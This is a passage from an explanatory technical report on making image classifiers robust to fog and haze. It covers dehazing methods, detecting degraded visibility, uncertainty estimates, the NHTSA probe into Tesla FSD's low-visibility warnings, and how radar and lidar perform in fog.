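*Atmospheric Noise-Resilient Image Classification in a Real-World Scenario* (Mehendale, Sahoo and Roul, 2025) seems to offer a simpler solution, classifying parking spaces as free or occupied in haze without dehazing the images. The method passes each image through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and gives the resulting 1,000 numbers to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates classes with a boundary. This version fits one surface close to each class and uses a loss meant to limit the influence of noisy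 examples. It scored 98.2%, compared with 88.6% for the best earlier system with a dehazer.

The two figures probably come from different test sets. The new classifier made 4 mistakes on 221 original pictures. The earlier systems' percentages do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 221, but they fit a set of 1,610 pictures that includes artificially altered copies. The original collection has only 752 pictures.

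The systems being compared also differ in several ways. Most of the earlier ones used a small classifier with three convolutional layers, and the study includes no ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same haze. The support vector machine may add little. Stronger features probably account for part of the gain, since the new system also beat the small classifier in haze-free car parks, by 2 points in one test and 8 in another.

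Mehendale and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and report the highest accuracy, 98.2%. If they chose the settings using the test pictures, that figure is too high. With a straight boundary instead of a curved one, accuracy on two haze-free tests was about 47% and 50%, no better than guessing, which is surprising for features from a good network. One passage describes the occupied spaces as hazy and the empty ones as haze-free. If that were accurate, the classifier could succeed by detecting haze instead of cars.

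Because the support vector machine was trained on hazy pictures, the study suggests at most that retraining only the last step of a classifier can be enough for an easy two-class task. It does not show that pretrained features are unaffected by haze.

### Training the restorer for the recogniser

Engineers who keep a restorer can train it for accuracy instead of appearance. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Deep Image Enhancement Network for Autonomous Driving in Bad Weather*, did this for lane detection, distance estimation and object detection. They minimise the sum

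L = L_pixel + αL_task + βL_match

L_pixel measures how far the restored picture is from the true clear one. L_task is the recogniser's error on the restored picture. L_match compares the last features of the restorer with those of the recogniser, after another small network has reduced each to 128 numbers. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. The recogniser is already trained and stays fixed, but the training program uses its errors to work out how each restored pixel should change.

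Optimising PSNR amounts to using a squared L_pixel alone. In the earlier example, PSNR favoured the picture with erased digits (mean squared error 256) over the one that was slightly too bright (400). Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95% on the bright picture and 5% on the one without digits. The classifier's usual loss, −ln(probability), is then 0.05 for the bright picture and 3.00 for the other. Adding 100 times this loss to the mean squared error gives totals of about 405 and 556, so training now favours the bright picture, which has readable digits.

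Lee and colleagues tested detection on 2,495 real images of rain and haze. The detector's mAP was 23.9 without restoration and 22.3 with a restorer trained only on pixels. Adding the detector's loss to the restorer's training raised mAP to 26.8, and also adding L_match raised it to 29.6. A smaller version of the restorer reached only 24.8. The larger version also had the best PSNR of the restorers tested on synthetic weather, so training for recognition did not have to reduce image quality.

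The larger restorer needs 146 billion operations for an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels, and the smaller one needs 57 billion. Both need fewer than the three older restorers in the comparison, but these operations are in addition to the recogniser's own. The study did not include a detector trained on bad weather, which would have needed no extra operations per image.

Mehendale and colleagues reported that training the dehazer and the parking classifier together improved most results in haze but consistently reduced accuracy in clear weather. The face-recognition system that Guo and colleagues described in 2026 limits this risk by restoring videos only when necessary, and it skips restoration for most clean ones.

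### One restorer for several networks

In *Robust ADAS*, Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024) point out that retraining a car's detector, lane finder and distance estimator separately is resource-intensive, and that the last two lack large collections of bad-weather pictures. A single image restorer could serve all three networks, and the driver could view the restored picture on a screen.

Shahzad and colleagues trained a restorer on synthetic fog, rain and snow and placed it in front of a detector trained on clear pictures. In what they call extreme fog, the restorer raised the detector's mAP from 4% to 70%, compared with 80% on clear pictures. This large recovery means that most of the objects were still present in the foggy pictures, so training the detector on this fog would probably have helped a lot too, but they did not test that. Their training and test fog also came from the same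 image library, which gave the restorer an advantage it would not have on a real road.

They say the added delay is the main drawback of their approach, but they did not measure it. To reduce it, they propose cutting each image into eight pieces so that a smaller restorer can process them. A restorer of the original size did at least as well on the pieces as on whole images, but they had not yet built the smaller one.

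## Recognising poor visibility while driving

Some remedies for fog make classification worse in clear weather. Normalisation statistics estimated in fog are wrong once the car leaves it, and a dehazer can distort an image that has no haze. A car that uses such a remedy therefore has to detect when its images are degraded. It also has to detect when no remedy will be enough, so that it can rely on other sensors, slow down or ask the driver to take over.

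The software needs to detect poor visibility before the car meets a hazard, even on an empty road. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and its software can recognise a stopped truck only from 50 m away. A driver who needs 3 seconds to take over covers 83 m in that time, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 64 m. If the software alerts the driver only when it recognises the truck, the car will hit it. With the same driver and braking, the car could stop within 50 m only if it were already travelling at about 45 km/h or less.

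### Haze classifiers and shift measures

One way to detect haze is to train a second classifier for it. *ADAM-Dehaze* made 25,000 synthetic foggy street scenes at three densities (β = 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09) and trained networks to tell the densities apart. The best network, DenseNet121, correctly classified 99.8% of 5,000 test images.

The task was easier than it would be on a road, because real fog can also have densities between those three values. The test fog probably came from the same program as the training fog. A haze classifier can suffer from distribution shift like any other classifier. For example, the weather classifier that Assion and colleagues trained on internet photographs recognised only 68% of the pictures of real fog in ACDC.

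Another approach needs no examples of fog. A program compares recent pictures with the training pictures and measures how much their distributions differ. A simple measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. The program describes each picture by a number, such as its average contrast, sorts the numbers into bins and computes

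PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i is the share of training pictures in bin i and q_i is the share of recent pictures. In this invented example, the car has just entered fog:

| Contrast | Training pictures | Recent pictures | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 20% | 55% | 0.354 |
| Low | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 0.220 |
| High | 20% | 5% | 0.208 |

The PSI is 0.78. Under a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, so this result would trigger a warning.

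The index needs many pictures to be reliable. Even without any shift, chance differences make it average about (B − 1)/n for B bins and n independent recent pictures. With 30 pictures, that is 0.1 for four bins and 0.3 for ten, so the ten-bin version would often raise a false alarm on a clear day. Using 300 frames would help, but collecting them at 30 frames per second takes 10 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 m. Successive frames also show nearly the same scene, so 300 of them provide much less information than 300 independent pictures.

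A high PSI doesn't identify the cause of a shift or show that the classifier is making mistakes. Dusk, a tunnel or a snowy field could also lower average contrast. The correlations between early channels that Liu and colleagues studied may work better than contrast, because they depend less on what the pictures show.

### Confidence and disagreement between networks

The classifier's confidence is the warning signal that needs the least extra computation, because the network already produces it. But haze can shift the scores so that a wrong answer gets a high probability, and a single network gives no sign that this has happened.

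An ensemble can reveal some of these errors. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Suppose that five networks look at a foggy speed-limit sign. Three give "30" a probability of 90%, and the other two give "80" a probability of 90% and "30" the remaining 10%. The average for "30" is

(3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58

When networks in an ensemble confidently predict different classes, averaging their predictions gives a low confidence, which can reveal poor visibility. This works only if the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on the same clear pictures may all mistake a faded sign for a blank disc, and the ensemble's confidence then stays high.

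Five networks also need about five times the computing of one. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less computing and uses only one network. It runs the same picture through the network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. If the answers vary a lot, the network is uncertain. When only the last layers have dropout, the program can run the early layers once and repeat only the last ones.

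*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from an indistinct image, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a network that has not learned to handle that kind of image. They correspond roughly to residual loss and mismatch loss, respectively. Disagreement within an ensemble mostly reveals epistemic uncertainty. If fog made 30 and 80 speed-limit signs look identical, well-trained networks would all agree on a probability of about 50% for each. The distinction could help a car choose a response, because dehazing or adaptation may reduce epistemic uncertainty, but if the image no longer contains the digits, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

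Diet and colleagues tested ensembles and several kinds of dropout on traffic images. They cropped single objects from BDD100K images, in seven classes including pedestrians, traffic signs and trucks, and trained three types of network to classify each object and predict its bounding box. The test images included real adverse weather, simulated rain and fog, unusual cases and objects outside the seven classes.

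Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates both fell significantly under some of these shifts, with accuracy dropping below 80% in heavy rain. ConvNeXt-Tiny was more robust than ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 under every shift and with every method of estimating uncertainty.

Heavy rain hurt classification more than it hurt box placement, while heavy fog did the opposite. Detection scores in fog may therefore overstate the harm to classification. However, the fog was simulated, and each cut-out contained an object, so the networks could not miss it altogether.

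In rain, dropout worked best in the layers that process local features, but in fog it had to be in the last layers. With well-chosen layers, it performed almost as well as an ensemble while using fewer computing resources. But an engineer has to choose the layers before knowing what weather the car will encounter, so any choice will give better warnings in some conditions than in others.

Earlier benchmarks that Diet and colleagues review are less encouraging. In one, ensembles gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates, and five networks were enough, but every method's estimates got worse as the shift grew. Adjusting a network's confidence after training worked on familiar pictures but failed under even a mild shift. In another benchmark, no method showed a reasonable rise in uncertainty, and the networks became more confident as the shift grew more severe.

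Those benchmarks used synthetic shifts, and Diet and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to synthetic shifts correlates little or not at all with robustness to natural ones, so the failures might be more or less common on real roads. In either case, low confidence is a useful reason for caution, but high confidence in fog is weak evidence that the classifier is right.

### Dehazing only when needed

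*From Fog to Failure* shows what can happen when a system dehazes every picture. Its developers built a three-stage system in which a small detector finds regions that may contain objects, a dehazer called AOD-NetX concentrates on those regions, and a larger detector examines the result. AOD-NetX is a version of AOD-Net with an added attention mechanism. The table gives mAP on clear and foggy pictures:

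| System | Clear | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| AOD-Net and YOLOv5x | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| AOD-NetX system with YOLOv5x | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 0.524 | 0.495 |
| AOD-Net and YOLOv8x | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| AOD-NetX system with YOLOv8x | 0.515 | 0.611 |

The AOD-NetX systems had the best scores in fog and the worst on clear pictures. AOD-NetX lowered the clear score by about 0.07 with YOLOv5x, but by only 0.01 with YOLOv8x. The paper highlights a 25.68% gain from clear to foggy pictures for the YOLOv5x system, but much of that gain comes from its low score on clear pictures. In fog, that system beat plain AOD-Net by only 0.03.

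The proposed explanation is that AOD-NetX distorts clear pictures because it trained mainly on foggy ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain AOD-Net trained on the same dataset and raised both detectors' scores on clear pictures. The attention mechanism or the small first-stage detector may be partly responsible. The rise in one score from 0.564 to 0.681 after haze removal on clear pictures is also surprising, and may depend on something particular to this test, such as a difference in contrast between its pictures and YOLOv5x's training pictures.

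Because fog is rare, even a moderate loss on clear pictures can outweigh a large gain in fog. Suppose that 3% of a car's pictures are foggy. Using AOD-NetX with YOLOv5x on every picture would change the average score by

0.03 × 0.13 − 0.97 × 0.07 ≈ −0.06

The system would do better than YOLOv5x alone only if more than about a third of the pictures were foggy. *From Fog to Failure* therefore suggests a module that estimates the haze and runs the dehazer only when the haze exceeds a threshold. In the example, even a module that recognised every foggy picture could mistake only about 6% of clear pictures for foggy ones before the resulting errors cancelled the benefit in fog.

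*ADAM-Dehaze* uses its haze classifier to choose among three dehazers of different sizes. Light, medium and heavy fog go to networks with two, four and six processing stages, which take 18, 38 and 50 milliseconds per picture, respectively. The reported average is 30 milliseconds, compared with 45 for a fixed six-stage network. At 30 frames per second a new picture arrives every 33 milliseconds, so only the smallest network would keep up on that hardware.

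The system saves time but has no option to leave a picture unchanged. If its β values are per metre, as is usual for street scenes, "light" fog already means a visibility of 100 m. A clear picture would presumably be classed as light fog and dehazed unnecessarily. A fourth branch that let clear pictures through unchanged would avoid this.

The detection results also don't test whether switching between dehazers helps. On real foggy photographs, *ADAM-Dehaze* reports an average mAP of 0.56, against 0.51 to 0.55 for five other dehazers, but its results there come from the two-stage network alone. They show only that this small dehazer works slightly better than the other five.

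### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) recognises poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision despite its name. The document that opened the investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

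FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. The investigation initially covered whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility in general, but has since narrowed to this software.

In March 2026, NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, a step required before it can pursue a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed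 further crashes with missing or late warnings, and in each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

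In a letter to Tesla dated July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how many pictures of fog, glare and dust the company used to train two versions of the software, and how many true and false alarms each version produced. These questions suggest that the software includes a trained classifier for poor visibility, which could itself fail in fog that differs from its training pictures.

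Drivers may also miss an alert when the system correctly detects poor visibility. The letter mentions a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks Tesla why it made these changes and what it did to reduce false alarms that make cars brake or slow down needlessly. A higher alarm threshold would reduce these false alarms but also delay or suppress some genuine warnings.

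Tesla maintains that cameras are sufficient. When the company stopped using radar, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He also argued that people drive with their eyes. In reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website, however, says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

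Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA records this claim and has asked for the technical details and test results. Using the sensor's raw data better might help if the camera's processing discards detail in bright areas. It would help less in fog, which reduces contrast before the light reaches the camera.

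Tesla's safety statistics don't settle the matter either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These are averages over all weather, so the collision rate in fog could be much higher. People also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would need figures for both kinds of driving in the same conditions.

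Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on August 12, 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* includes a timeline to October 2026 that lists no recall over poor visibility. It also describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow down for a railway crossing in fog and that he swerved at the last moment. The public may not learn much more from crash records. Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how informative the redacted federal records are in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

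The case does not show that an image classifier caused any of the nine crashes. FSD is a whole driving system, and a crash could result from a missed object, an error in tracking or planning, a late warning or an inattentive driver. The public documents do not separate these causes, nor do they separate fog from glare and dust. A vehicle that FSD never detected suggests a failure of detection rather than classification. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects, with separate figures for each task, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would help to distinguish detection failures from classification failures.

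A crash rate also cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because the number of miles that FSD has driven in poor visibility is not public. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related. It has raised concerns about the warning software but has not concluded that the software is defective.

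### What radar and lidar add in fog

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. Car radars mostly use wavelengths of about 4 mm, far larger than fog droplets, so fog scatters little of the signal. Radar can therefore detect a vehicle ahead that fog hides from the camera, and it measures the vehicle's distance and speed directly. But its picture is coarse and doesn't show the digits on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Heavy rain weakens its signal, and echoes from bridges and metal barriers can make a stopped car hard to pick out.

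A second sensor is most useful if the car knows how far to trust each one. Suppose that a camera estimates the distance to a truck with a typical error of 1 m in clear air and 10 m in fog, while a radar's error is always 2 m and independent of the camera's. The best weighted average gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1/error². In clear air, that is 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar. If the car keeps these weights in fog, the typical error of the combined estimate is

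√[(0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 2)²] ≈ 8 m

which is four times the error of the radar alone. If the car recognises the fog and gives the radar 96% of the weight, the error falls to just under 2 m. Musk's objection that radar can make the combined signal worse is reasonable for a system with badly chosen weights, but in fog the camera would be the sensor to discount.

Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared. Fog affects it more than Jalopnik suggests in claiming that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. Lidar's wavelength of about one micrometre is smaller than most fog droplets, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light. The pulse also crosses the fog twice, so the echo is weakened to t² of its clear-air strength, where t is the fraction of light that survives a one-way trip. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, t² is 5% for an object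 50 m away and 0.25% for one 100 m away.

Lidar still has some advantages over a camera in fog. It supplies its own light, so it works at night. It also times each echo, so a program can often separate the light reflected by nearby droplets from the later echo of a truck, whereas a camera adds up all the light that reaches a pixel. In dense fog, however, the droplets can create false points close to the car, and the truck's echo may be too weak to detect.

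Radar and lidar mostly add information about where objects are and how fast they are moving. This could help a car avoid a truck that its camera has missed, but if fog hid a speed limit sign, the car would need a map or an earlier, clearer view of the sign to know the limit.
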